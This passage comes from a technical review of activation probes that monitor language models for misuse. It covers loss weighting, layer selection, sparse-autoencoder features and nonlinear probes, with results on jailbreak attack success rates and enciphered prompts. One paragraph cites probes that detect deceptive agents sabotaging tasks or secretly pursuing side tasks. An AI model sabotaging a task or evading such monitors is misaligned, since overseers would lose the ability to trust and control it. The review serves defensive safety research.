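Both sums run over the positions with a full window of M tokens, so the weights add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. When τ is very small, only the highest score counts, and when it is very large, all positions count equally. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use τ = 1.

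For example, an exchange might have 100 positions with a smoothed logit of −3, followed by 20 at +3.

| | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange labeled harmful | 2.55 | 0.09 |
| Exchange labeled harmless | 0.55 | 3.01 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has worked well, giving the opening a low score and the dangerous part a high one. Equal weights would still produce a large loss because of the low scores on the opening. Softmax weights keep the loss small because the 100 low-scoring positions get only about 1% of the total weight. If the exchange is harmless, the 20 high-scoring positions are a false alarm, and they get almost all the weight, so the loss is large.

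The weighting is deliberately asymmetric because a confident false alarm cuts off the answer, while a low score before the harm begins is correct. Weighting positions by the absolute value of z̄ₜ would treat −3 and +3 alike. In the example, the loss for the harmful exchange would then return to 2.55.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested both changes on a probe that reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 rather than one. Either change alone lowered the attack success rate, and the two together lowered it further, to about 1.4%. The combined method also beat two losses based on the highest score so far. One of these updates the weights only through the highest-scoring position, which can make training difficult. The other introduces the maximum gradually to avoid that problem.

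A single-layer probe faces the same labeling problem, so both changes will probably help it too, though the size of the gain may differ. The test also cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show whether this training would prevent the false alarms that Kramár and colleagues saw on prompts of 900,000 tokens.

Another solution is to label smaller pieces of text. Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of otherwise identical probes, one with a label for each chunk and the other with one label for the whole session. Both used a softmax-weighted loss. In one pair, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.896 at finding harmful requests and 0.860 at finding harmful assistance, while the session-trained probe scored 0.654 and 0.624 (guessing scores 0.5). The session-trained probe was slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.960 against 0.943.

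These probes had a memory of earlier tokens, so the numbers may not apply to linear probes. The results still suggest that softmax weighting can't fully make up for coarse labels in long agent sessions. Session labels may be good enough if the system will block or review whole sessions, but chunk labels are worth the extra work when it has to act on a particular request or step. Alfano and colleagues produced chunk labels by having a language model answer a series of policy questions about each chunk, and they left the chunk unlabeled if the answers were inconclusive.

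### How many harmful examples a probe needs

A linear probe can learn something from very few harmful examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to recognize spam emails and dishonest answers by a language model, using as few as one positive example. They compared balanced training sets with sets that added 1,750 negative examples for spam and 340 for honesty.

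With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty across the five best probe types. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gain nearly disappeared. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave the two classes equal total weight in the loss so that the negatives wouldn't dominate training. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive has the same weight as 350 negatives.

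A language model also wrote new spam emails based on the real ones. Using these to double the number of positives helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the positives to 10 or 20 times the original number made performance worse, apparently because the probes learned the style of the synthetic emails.

These results are encouraging for new kinds of misuse, where a developer may have only a few confirmed cases. But spam is much easier to recognize than a disguised cyberattack, and the researchers kept only examples that the model could judge correctly. The extra negatives were also less useful when the test data changed from emails to spam text messages, where they lowered recall by 3.1 points.

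A few examples from real use can improve a probe already trained on synthetic data. McKenzie and colleagues saw a clear gain from 32 such examples, half of them high-stakes. Synthetic data still helped when they had 256 real examples. The mean probe was strongest when training data were scarce, while probes that learn token weights needed more data.

More training data eventually stops helping a linear probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used about a quarter of their exchanges and found no benefit from adding the rest. But Alfano and colleagues found that their recurrent probe kept improving up to about a million labeled chunks. This may be partly because their probe has about 350,000 parameters, while a linear probe on one layer has a few thousand.

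The kind of data matters as well as the amount. At its stricter threshold, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 92.1% of harmful synthetic sessions but only 72.7% of harmful sessions from deployment data, although its training data included both kinds.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

A linear probe can take the output of a sparse autoencoder as input instead of raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, called features, only a few of which are nonzero at a time. Single features often correspond to recognizable concepts, so a probe could in principle use just the few that are relevant to misuse.

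Tillman and Mossing trained an autoencoder with about 512,000 features on GPT-4o activations. For each text, they took the highest value of each feature across all tokens. They then trained a probe on the 1,000 features that best separated the two classes. This probe detected harassment and violence better than a probe on the raw activation of the last token, but it was worse at judging the sentiment of movie reviews when training examples were few. It also generalized worse than the raw probe in two of four tests where the language or message format changed.

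Some of the gain came from how tokens were combined, not from the features alone. Taking the maximum over tokens was important for the autoencoder probe but made the raw probe worse. This is plausible because a high value of one autoencoder feature can mean that a concept is present somewhere in the text, which is usually not true of a single raw activation value.

Other evidence is less favorable to autoencoder probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compared them with conventional methods on more than 100 datasets. Tillman and Mossing report that the autoencoder probes rarely beat the best alternative. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), which studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, found them less accurate than raw probes. But they were easier to interpret, because a few features had large weights and the rest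 had weights near zero.

Sparse-autoencoder features also require more computation. At a width of 4,096, computing all 512,000 features would take about 4 billion operations per token, roughly half as many as running a 4-billion-parameter external classifier. Tillman and Mossing reduced this by changing the autoencoder so that each feature can be computed separately. A probe that uses 1,000 features would then need about 8 million operations, which is a small amount but still around 1,000 times as many as a linear probe on the raw activation. They also trained the autoencoder on more than 140 billion tokens. Raw activations are the better default for catching misuse. An autoencoder is more useful for finding out why a probe flags a text, for example whether a single word such as "emergency" triggers it.

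## Choosing which layers to read

A developer can train a probe on the activations of any layer of the model. One option is to train a probe on each layer and keep the one that does best on validation data. Another is to concatenate the activations of several layers into one vector and train a single probe on it. A third is to train a probe on each layer and average their scores.

### Concatenation and averaging

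Let hₗ be the activation at layer l. A linear probe on L concatenated layers has a block of weights wₗ for each layer, so its score is a sum of per-layer scores:

z = w₁ · h₁ + w₂ · h₂ + … + w_L · h_L + b

The average of L separately trained probes, with weights vₗ and constants cₗ, looks very similar:

z = (1/L) Σₗ (vₗ · hₗ + cₗ)

The two formulas are identical if wₗ = vₗ/L and b is the average of the constants. A concatenated probe can therefore reproduce any average of linear probes, as long as the developer averages logits rather than probabilities. Separate training fits each probe to distinguish harmful from harmless text on its own, while joint training lets the weights at one layer correct for errors at another.

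For example, suppose a number at layer A rises with both harmful intent and technical vocabulary, while a number at layer B rises only with technical vocabulary.

| Text | Layer A | Layer B | Average of separate probes | Joint probe (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, technical | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful, plain | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harmful, technical | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

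Layer B alone gives no information about harm, so a probe trained on it learns a weight of zero. Averaging the two layers' probe scores therefore only halves layer A's score, and the harmless technical text still ranks above the harmful plain text. The joint probe subtracts the vocabulary signal and separates the classes perfectly.

This flexibility makes the joint probe easier to overfit, because it must fit many more weights to the same texts. A strong penalty on large weights reduces overfitting but also removes most of the benefit. As the penalty grows, each weight comes to depend only on how the number it multiplies relates to the label, and the joint probe ranks texts almost as the average would.

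Averaging helps to the extent that the layers make different errors. If every per-layer score has error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/L)

With six layers and a correlation of 0.9, the typical error shrinks by only about 4%. Neighboring layers are likely to be highly correlated, because each layer makes only a fairly small change to the vector it receives.

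Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, used per-layer averaging in *Telling FIBS*. Their probes detect statements a model believes to be false, and the tests used agents that sabotage a task, so the work concerns deception by models rather than misuse by people. They trained a separate probe on each of six layers, spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, and averaged only the probes with a training loss below 0.6. Always predicting a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, so this rule drops layers where the probe barely beats guessing.

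They also built two probes that combine layers during training. One concatenates the layers and projects the result to a much shorter vector, and the other is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers. Both also read more tokens than the averaged probes, so we can't tell from their scores which way of combining layers is best.

### What a single layer leaves out

The residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer, is a sum. The vector entering layer m is the starting vector h₀ plus the updates u from all earlier layers:

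hₘ = h₀ + u₀ + u₁ + … + uₘ₋₁

A linear probe on this vector computes

w · hₘ = w · h₀ + w · u₀ + … + w · uₘ₋₁

A probe on layer m alone applies the same weights to the updates from all earlier layers and cannot use the updates from layer m onward. In a concatenated probe, the weights on update uₖ are the sum of the probe's weights wₗ for all layers l after k. Training can set that sum separately for each update, so the probe can use what layer 20 added while giving no weight to what layer 5 added.

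An all-layer probe has access to more information than a single-layer probe, but the extra information may not help. Later layers compute their updates from earlier ones, so a well-chosen layer may already contain nearly everything relevant to misuse. That layer may also hold the information in a form that a small nonlinear network can extract but a weighted sum can't.

### Evidence for reading all layers

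The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained linear probes on different numbers of layers of Claude Sonnet 4, using the smoothing and weighted loss described earlier. All the probes used thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat. The probe that read every layer had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, and probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

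A rate of 1.4% across roughly 7,000 exchanges means about 100 successful attacks. Chance alone would move that count by about 20 in either direction, or 0.3 percentage points, so it could explain very small gaps between probes. The result may also depend on how the smaller sets of layers were chosen. The paper distinguishes them by their number of layers, and a poorly placed layer would make a single-layer probe look worse than necessary. Still, performance declines steadily with fewer layers, which is good evidence that a linear probe on this model benefits from reading all of them.

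Two other developers read a single layer. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used one fixed layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash for all their probes, and they list the lack of an all-layer comparison as a limitation. They suggest that their probe designs could be combined with Anthropic's approach.

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI searched a little more widely. For each of six probe designs, they tried the inputs to blocks 23, 26 and 30 of Beam (blocks are layers, numbered from zero). They varied the learning rate, smoothing and other training settings at the same time, testing 648 configurations in total. They chose the best configurations by recall on validation data at a 5% false positive rate.

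Their own probe, ICP, and two attention-based designs did best on block 26. The probe with a small nonlinear network and no memory and the two remaining designs did best on block 30. No design did best on block 23. A developer who changes the probe's design should therefore repeat the layer search. However, blocks 26 and 30 may be about equally good, and small differences on the validation data may have decided between them.

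These choices are compatible with Anthropic's result. The Google DeepMind and Reflection AI designs are mostly nonlinear, and many can also weight tokens differently or retain information from earlier ones, which might recover some of what a linear probe gains from additional layers. The harm domains and texts also differ.

A fair test would compare a probe that reads one layer with a probe that reads all layers, using the same model, texts, labels, aggregation rule and loss, at the same false positive rate. The single layer should be the one that performs best on validation data, out of all the model's layers. Each probe needs its own search over penalties and learning rates, because settings that suit 4,096 inputs may work poorly for 188,000. Kramár and colleagues found that nonlinear probes vary considerably with their random starting point, so a test that includes them would need several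 training runs of each.

Testing a nonlinear probe with as many weights as the all-layer linear probe would also be useful. In Anthropic's 46-layer example, that would be about 188,000 weights, almost exactly the number in a network that feeds one layer into 46 hidden units. If that network performed as well as the linear probe, a developer would need to read only one layer.

### Finding the best single layer

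Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, propose a systematic way to pick a layer. They use linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction along which the two classes are far apart compared with the spread within each class. If m₁ and m₀ are the average activations of unsafe and safe prompts at a layer, and S measures the spread within the classes, that direction is

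w ∝ S⁻¹ (m₁ − m₀)

One method computes a direction at every layer from 500 training prompts, half of them unsafe. It then scores 100 validation prompts along each direction and keeps the layer with the highest AUROC. Finally, it trains an ordinary linear classifier on that layer.

The formula needs no iterative training. But 500 prompts are too few to invert S when activations have several thousand numbers, so the calculation needs regularization. A developer could instead train a logistic regression on each layer and compare the results on the validation data. One pass through the model provides the activations for every layer, and each fit takes little compute.

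Ermellino and colleagues point out that earlier work often chose the layer by its score on the whole test set. This inflates the reported score, because the chosen layer scored highest partly by chance. With 50 unsafe and 50 safe prompts, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.02. If 46 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 0.05 too high on average. The real inflation is smaller because neighboring layers make similar errors, but a developer can avoid it by testing the chosen layer on separate prompts.

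Because of this standard error, 100 validation prompts are enough to find a good region of the model but not to reliably rank neighboring layers. They are even less adequate for estimating very low false positive rates, so a developer choosing a layer for misuse detection needs a much larger set of harmless texts.

The classifiers' F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, exceeded 0.90 for finance, regulation and law but was only in the low to mid 0.70s for toxic language. The researchers tested small models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, on safety problems much broader than weapons or cyberattacks. Even if a single direction captures the distinction in those tests, as they claim, one layer may not be enough to detect disguised misuse of a large model.

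### Learning how much each layer counts

A probe can also learn how much weight to give each layer, so that the developer doesn't have to pick. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, first summarize all the tokens at each layer as one vector, vₗ. In their simpler learned design, each layer then gets a relevance score and a share of the total weight:

sₗ = tanh(g · vₗ), αₗ = exp(sₗ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

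Here g is a list of trained weights, and tanh keeps each score between −1 and 1. A linear classifier with weights w and a constant b reads the weighted sum of the layer vectors, so the final score is

z = Σₗ αₗ (w · vₗ) + b

This method applies the same weights w at every layer, unlike concatenation. But it is more flexible in how it combines the layers, because the shares αₗ depend on the text, while a concatenated linear probe combines them in the same way for every text.

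The tanh function also keeps the probe from focusing on a single layer. Their main test model, Llama 3.2 3B, has 28 layers, and the probe reads the initial token vectors as well, which makes 29 summaries. Even if one summary scores 1 and all the others −1, its share is only

e / (e + 28/e) ≈ 0.21

So the probe can emphasize some layers but can't really choose one.

Meyoyan and Del Corro compared this design with two others on ToxicChat, a set of real chat prompts labeled for toxicity and jailbreaks. One uses fixed pooling, which takes a mean or maximum over tokens and then over layers. The other is larger and based on self-attention.

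| Method | Trained weights | F1 on Llama 3.2 3B | F1 on GPT-OSS-20B | F1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pooling | 2,000–3,000 | 73.5 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| Learned scores | 80,000–100,000 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 80.9 |
| Self-attention | 26–35 million | 84.5 | 86.2 | 83.8 |

The ranking is the same on all three models. But each method handles layers the same way it handles tokens, so the learned designs change both steps at once. Some or all of the gain could come from better token weighting. Testing learned layer weights with a fixed token rule would settle this.

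For a linear probe, concatenation is a better way to use several layers than fixed pooling because it keeps them separate. Fixed pooling blends the layers before they reach the classifier, so the classifier can't give them different weights. On WildGuardMix, a larger set of safety prompts, fixed pooling scored 82.8 even though it covered every layer of Llama 3.2 3B. That was slightly worse than the 83.8 from a classifier that read only the model's output scores for the first token. Using learned scores instead of fixed pooling gave 86.0.

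### Attention and MLP outputs

A developer also has to decide what to read within a layer. Each layer produces an attention output, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP output, which comes from a small neural network that processes each token separately. (This network is part of the language model and is unrelated to an MLP probe.) Google DeepMind and Reflection AI read the residual stream, which contains the sum of both outputs over all earlier layers.

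In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) compared these three places to read. They trained linear probes on concatenated activations from every layer of three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Their chemical-weapons tests used 895 harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming and several thousand harmless ones, mostly science questions. The table shows the best place to read in each case and its lead over the residual stream, in points of log-space AUROC.

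| Model | Biological misuse | Chemical misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attention output, +1.5 | MLP output, +12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | MLP output, +3.6 | MLP output, +6.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Attention output, +2.4 | MLP output, +10.9 |

For the chemical tests, He and colleagues report that probes on MLP and attention outputs beat residual-stream probes by 7 to 12 points across several aggregation rules. A 12-point lead on this measure means that the probe catches, on average, 12 more of every 100 harmful prompts.

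That range seems to overstate how well attention outputs do. With He and colleagues' own training method, MLP outputs beat attention outputs by as much as 9.8 points on one of the models. MLP outputs were never more than 12 points ahead of the residual stream, so attention outputs led the residual stream by at most 2.2 points on that model.

The biological results are also more mixed than the paper's summary, which describes both outputs as consistently better than the residual stream. On Llama, attention outputs beat the residual stream by 1.5 points and MLP outputs by 3.5, so MLP outputs scored 2 points below the residual stream. These differences could be partly noise, since scores on Llama in the chemical tests had standard deviations of up to 2.8 points.

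One likely reason for the chemical gains is that neighboring residual-stream vectors are nearly identical. To isolate what one layer added, a probe needs large weights of opposite sign on two neighboring layers, and a weight penalty or a short training run discourages such weights. Even with such weights, the probe would recover only the sum of the attention and MLP outputs. Reading one of these outputs directly avoids both problems.

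If this explanation is right, the finding may not carry over to single-layer probes, because an MLP output contains only what one layer added, while the residual stream contains everything up to that point. A developer who reads one layer should probably start with the residual stream. For an all-layer probe, MLP and attention outputs are worth testing, and they need no more weights than the residual stream because they have the same width.

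### The cost of more layers

In Anthropic's example, reading all 46 layers instead of one increases a linear probe's weights from about 4,100 to about 188,000, which is still far fewer than the guarded model has. Overfitting is also less of a risk than you might expect from the number of weights, at least with Anthropic's training set, where a quarter of the exchanges was enough for the all-layer probe.

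Adding layers increases size and computation more in a nonlinear probe than in a linear one. ICP first projects 5,120 numbers down to 64, which uses nearly 330,000 of its 349,697 weights. Alfano and colleagues describe a version that gives each layer its own projection and joins the results. With two layers, this version would have about twice as many weights as ICP and need about twice as much arithmetic.

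Moving the activations is usually a bigger concern than the arithmetic. In Anthropic's example, at two bytes per number, the activations for each token take up about 377 kilobytes across all layers, compared with 8 kilobytes for one layer. For a prompt of 19,000 tokens, that comes to about 7 gigabytes for all layers and 0.16 gigabytes for one.

A linear probe can avoid most of this traffic because its score is a sum over layers. The serving engine can compute wₗ · hₗ as soon as layer l finishes, while the activation is still in fast memory, and add the result to a running total, so it keeps only one number per token. However, developers have to add a step to the serving engine for every layer, whereas a single-layer probe needs only one.

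A probe on a middle layer can also score a token while the model is still running the remaining layers, which reduces the delay the probe adds. An all-layer probe can't finish until the last layer has run.

Reading more layers also takes more storage if the developer saves activations for training. Goodfire needed about 33 terabytes, after compression, for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking over 3 billion tokens. Saving all 61 layers would take roughly 2 petabytes. Anthropic reran the model during training instead. A developer who doesn't want to do that could read a handful of layers spread over the model's depth, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. For a 46-layer model, saving six layers would take 13% of the storage needed for all of them.

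Whichever layers a probe reads, it has to be retrained for each new model. For its Claude Sonnet 4.5 safeguard, Anthropic used a probe on that model's own activations rather than the probe from its Claude Sonnet 4 experiments. A developer using a single-layer probe also has to repeat the search for the best layer, which may differ between models. An all-layer probe needs no search, but retraining it involves far more data.

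Smaller changes to a model may not require a new probe. He et al. fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to read ciphers that scramble or replace letters, then applied a probe trained on the original model. The probe reached an AUROC of up to 98.85% on enciphered text, close to its 99.90% on plain text. Without the fine-tuning, the model couldn't read the ciphers and the probe's AUROC was only about 60%. A developer should still recheck the probe's threshold on harmless traffic after any fine-tuning.

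## Adding a small nonlinear network to each token

A linear probe gives every number in an activation a fixed weight, so a given number always pushes the score in the same direction, whatever the other numbers are. An MLP probe doesn't have this restriction. It computes several weighted sums of the activation, sets the negative ones to zero, and then takes a weighted sum of the results:

a = ReLU(A x + c)

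z = v · a + b

Here x is the activation and ReLU(u) = max(0, u). The entries of a are the hidden units, and the matrix A holds one row of weights for each. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an old name for this kind of network. Without the ReLU, the two formulas would reduce to a single weighted sum and the probe would be linear.

### What a weighted sum can't separate

Suppose three numbers in the activation measure how much a text explains an exploit (E), how precisely it identifies a target (T), and how clearly it shows that the target's owner has given permission (P). A text is harmful only if it explains an exploit and identifies a target but doesn't show that the owner has given permission.

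If each number can only be 0 or 1, a linear probe has no trouble with this rule. The sum E + T − P is 2 for harmful texts and at most 1 for all others. The trouble starts when the numbers vary in strength, as in these invented texts:

| Text | E | T | P | MLP logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Long lesson about an exploit | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Detailed description of a company's network | 0 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
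| Authorized security test | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Request for an attack | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |

The values for the attack are exactly the average of the values for the first three texts. Its linear score is therefore the average of their scores, so at least one of the three harmless texts scores as high as the attack, whatever weights the probe uses. An MLP probe can separate the texts with three hidden units:

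z = ReLU(E) − ReLU(E − T) − 3 ReLU(P) − 0.5

The first two terms together give the smaller of E and T, so a very detailed exploit can't make up for a missing target.

Real activations may not pose this problem. The guarded model has its own nonlinear networks in every layer, and by the layer the probe reads, it may already have combined exploit, target and permission into something close to a single direction. A linear probe would then perform almost as well as a nonlinear one.

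An MLP probe's score also depends on whether the developer averages before or after the network. A linear probe gives the same score either way. Suppose a text has one token with the values of the exploit lesson and another with the values of the network description. Scoring each token with the MLP probe and averaging the logits gives −0.5. Averaging the activations first gives E = T = 1.5 and a logit of +1.0. Averaging first lets the network combine evidence from different parts of a text, but it would also flag a document whose two parts are unrelated. Averaging first also needs only one run of the network per text, although a streaming probe has to update its score at every token.

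### Size and arithmetic

Nearly all of an MLP probe's weights are in its first step, because each hidden unit has one weight for every number in the activation. In Reflection AI's ICP, the first step has 327,680 of the 349,697 weights, while a linear probe on the same layer has 5,121 in total.

Alfano and colleagues also trained an MLP probe without a memory for comparison. They searched over settings and chose 128 hidden units for it, twice as many as for ICP. As a result, it needs about 1.31 million operations per token, compared with 688,000 for ICP, despite its simpler design. A linear probe of the same width needs about 10,000. Even the MLP probe needs only about 0.003% of the arithmetic that Beam does for each token.

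Other developers use networks of similar size. Kramár and colleagues pass each activation through two layers of 100 units, and Hollinsworth and colleagues use 256 hidden units in their deception probes. Networks this small add too little computation to be a reason to prefer a linear probe, so the choice depends on how much accuracy the network adds and how much harder it is to train.

### Truncated polynomial classifiers

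Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, propose a nonlinear probe that a developer can run in part or in full. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts with an ordinary linear probe and adds products of activation values:

z = b + Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ + Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ + Σᵢⱼₖ wᵢⱼₖ xᵢ xⱼ xₖ + …

The second-order term covers all pairs of values, the third-order term all triples, and so on up to fifth order. In the exploit example, the product E × T is 0 for the first three texts and 1 for the attack, so a second-order term is enough to distinguish the attack from the other texts.

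Giving every product its own weight would be impractical. Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 activation values per layer, which makes about 29 million pairs and 155 billion triples. Oldfield and colleagues instead build the term of order k from 64 weighted sums, each raised to the power k:

Σᵣ λᵣ (uᵣ · x)ᵏ, for r = 1 to 64

This works because raising a sum to a power produces products of its parts. For instance, E × T equals ((E + T)² − (E − T)²)/4. The term resembles an MLP probe with 64 hidden units, except that it uses a power instead of ReLU. Each order above the first adds 344,128 weights, and the full fifth-order classifier has 1,381,889.

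The developer trains the probe one order at a time. They fit the linear probe by logistic regression and freeze it, then train the second-order term to improve the combined score, freeze that, and continue with the higher orders. Stopping after any order therefore leaves a usable classifier. When Oldfield and colleagues trained all the orders together, the shortened versions did not work reliably.

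In use, the classifier can stop as soon as its probability falls below a low cutoff or rises above a high one. Suppose the developer sets the cutoffs at 0.2 and 0.8. A prompt with a linear logit of −2 has a probability of 0.12, so the classifier stops. A prompt with a logit of 0.5 has a probability of 0.62, so the classifier computes the second-order term. If that adds 1.5, the probability rises to 0.88 and the classifier stops. On Gemma, this procedure was often about as accurate as the full polynomial, and on average it used only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe.

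The saving matters little in practice because the full polynomial takes about 2.8 million operations per prompt, while Gemma takes about 54 billion per token. The stopping rule also suits a threshold of 0.5 better than the thresholds companies use. A system that acts only above 0.99 needs the higher-order terms for prompts that score near 0.99, but the rule would already have stopped on those prompts. And if the linear term confidently scores a disguised attack as harmless, the rule stops before applying the higher-order terms.

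Oldfield and colleagues also claim interpretability as an advantage, because the second-order term shows how much each pair of activation values contributed to the score. For a prompt asking how to make a nuclear bomb, the logit was 18.11, but the largest contributions they show from any single pair were 0.005. The decision was spread over a huge number of pairs, and they acknowledge that people can't easily interpret the result.

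### Linear and MLP probes on the same prompts

Oldfield and colleagues also tested fairly directly what nonlinearity adds. They trained linear, MLP and polynomial probes on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and about 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to get past safeguards. All the probes took the same input, one layer's activations averaged over the prompt. The MLP had about as many weights as the full polynomial. The table gives F1 scores on the test prompts, averaged over five training runs, and the MLP's lead over the linear probe on validation and test prompts.

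| Model | Linear | MLP | Polynomial | MLP lead, validation | MLP lead, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | +0.48 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | +1.80 | −0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | +0.84 | +1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | +2.02 | +0.53 |

On average, the linear probe scored 0.5 points below the MLP and 0.9 points below the polynomial on the test prompts. In a test set of this size, half a point is about eight prompts. The MLP's average lead on validation prompts was 1.3 points, more than twice as large. The validation prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so part of what the MLP learned was probably specific to that collection.

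Choosing a better layer helped about as much as adding the network. At Gemma's layer 40, the linear probe scored 86.86 and the MLP 88.20. Moving the linear probe to layer 32 raised its score to 88.03 without adding any weights. For Llama 3.2 3B, the main comparison covered only layers 16 and 20. In a later search over six layers, both the linear probe and the polynomial did best on validation data at layer 12. At that layer, they scored 84.62 and 84.78 on the test prompts, so the polynomial's lead shrank from 1.2 points to less than 0.2.

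The gains were larger on some tests. On Gemma, the polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on harmful prompts about individuals' private information and on those about social stereotypes. These are the best results among many small categories, and neither category is closely related to weapons or cyberattacks. When Oldfield and colleagues applied the Gemma probes to ToxicChat without retraining them, the polynomial wrongly flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 12.5% for the linear probe. It also caught slightly more of the toxic prompts. On a set of OpenAI moderation data, the two probes' false positive rates were nearly the same, at 32.0% and 32.6%.

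All of these figures use a threshold of 0.5, where false positive rates are far higher than a company could accept. They don't show whether an MLP catches more misuse at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An MLP's advantage at 0.5 could disappear at the higher threshold needed for that rate, or it could grow if the MLP is good at giving low scores to the harmless prompts that look most dangerous.

### Evidence from probes that differ in other ways

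Google DeepMind and OpenAI have nevertheless moved to nonlinear designs. According to Alfano and colleagues, the probes the two companies described in 2026 pass each token through an MLP, while Anthropic's is linear. But their probes also combine tokens in more complex ways than Anthropic's does, so their success can't be credited to the MLP alone.

A badly trained linear probe can also make nonlinear probes look better than they are. Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on 12 public datasets covering truthfulness, ethics and news topics, using Gemma 2 9B. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with about 0.975 for an attention-based probe that includes an MLP. But a logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944 on the same datasets, which reduces the gap from 0.16 to 0.03. They attribute their linear probe's low score to training settings they had tuned for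 much larger probes. The same problem may have affected their linear probes for cyberattacks, so some of the gap between linear and nonlinear probes in that study could be due to poor training.

Hollinsworth and colleagues offer some support from a different setting, reporting that probes with more capacity were better at detecting agents that secretly pursue a side task. But their largest probes also read more tokens, so the improvement may not come from capacity alone. Sabotage by a model may also produce different activations from a user's request for help with an attack.

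### Random starting points

An MLP probe is harder to train than a linear one. Unlike logistic regression, it can reach many different solutions depending on its random starting weights. These solutions may fit the training texts equally well but give different scores to unusual texts.

An MLP also has more settings to tune. Oldfield and colleagues tried six penalty strengths for their linear probe, but for each MLP they tried 27 combinations of learning rate, weight penalty and dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training to reduce overfitting.

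Kramár and colleagues measured the effect of the starting point by training every design from 100 random seeds. For each design, they picked the seed with the lowest weighted error on validation data and compared its test error with that of the middle-ranked seed. Picking the best seed lowered the test error by only 0.3 percentage points for the median design. The average reduction was 0.8 points, because a few unstable designs gained much more.

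Changing the probe's design reduced the error by more than ten times the median gain from choosing a seed. With a middle-ranked seed, the error was 6.4% for the linear probe that averages over tokens and 2.5% to 2.7% for the best design (the paper's text and table differ slightly). Most of this improvement probably came from better ways of combining tokens, since an attention-based probe that also contained an MLP still missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts.

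Choosing seeds by their test results would have lowered the error by about 2.1 points on average. Choosing them on validation data achieved only about a third of that gain. The validation data lacked several kinds of text found in the test sets, such as long prompts and jailbreaks, so it couldn't show which seeds would handle them well. A developer would probably gain more from adding such texts to the validation set than from training another hundred seeds.

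The aggregation rule also affects how much a probe's error varies with the seed, even when the probe is linear. The linear probe that takes the highest moving average had an error of 8.4% with a middle-ranked seed and 4.7% with its best one, compared with 6.4% and 6.1% for the linear probe that averages over all tokens. A maximum depends on a few extreme tokens, where small changes in the weights matter most. In principle, the seed shouldn't affect either probe, but Kramár and colleagues stopped training after 1,000 steps, probably before the weights had fully settled.

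A developer should train an MLP probe with several random seeds, which takes little compute once the activations are in memory. Comparing two designs with one seed each can easily give the wrong ranking.

### How much data a nonlinear probe can use

A probe with hundreds of thousands of weights can memorize a small training set. Oldfield and colleagues did not test their classifiers on small datasets, but they expect that both polynomials and MLPs would need stronger penalties there. Kramár and colleagues, however, saw at most mild overfitting on validation data after 1,000 passes over their 3,175 training examples. The validation prompts were mostly short, like the training prompts, so this result doesn't rule out overfitting to short prompts.

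To measure how performance grows with data, Alfano and colleagues trained ICP's recurrent design, the MLP probe and an attention-based probe on sets of 10 to 1,041,072 labeled chunks, with each set containing all the smaller ones. At 10,000 chunks, the recurrent and MLP probes found harmful chunks about equally well. With more data, the recurrent probe improved faster.

In the main comparison, which used the whole training set, the MLP probe scored 0.835 on chunks and ICP scored 0.884, corresponding to average recall of about 69% and 78%. The gap was much smaller on whole sessions, with about 88% for the MLP probe and 90% for ICP. A developer with 10,000 labeled chunks therefore has little reason to expect a benefit from ICP's memory, at least on similar data.

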